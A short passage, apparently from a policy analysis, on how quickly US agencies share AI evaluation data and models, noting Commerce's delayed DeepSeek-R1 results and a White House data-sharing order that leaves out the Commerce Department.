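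Handover can be quick. The 30-day limit in NSM-25 would have been short enough for a two-year forecast, and some delays happen inside a single office, as when Commerce held back its DeepSeek-R1 results for months. Whether the offices share at all matters more. The White House gave the DNI, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the NSA until early October 2026 to start exchanging AI data and models for their national security work, but it did not include the Commerce Department, whose center has the broadest access to developers.
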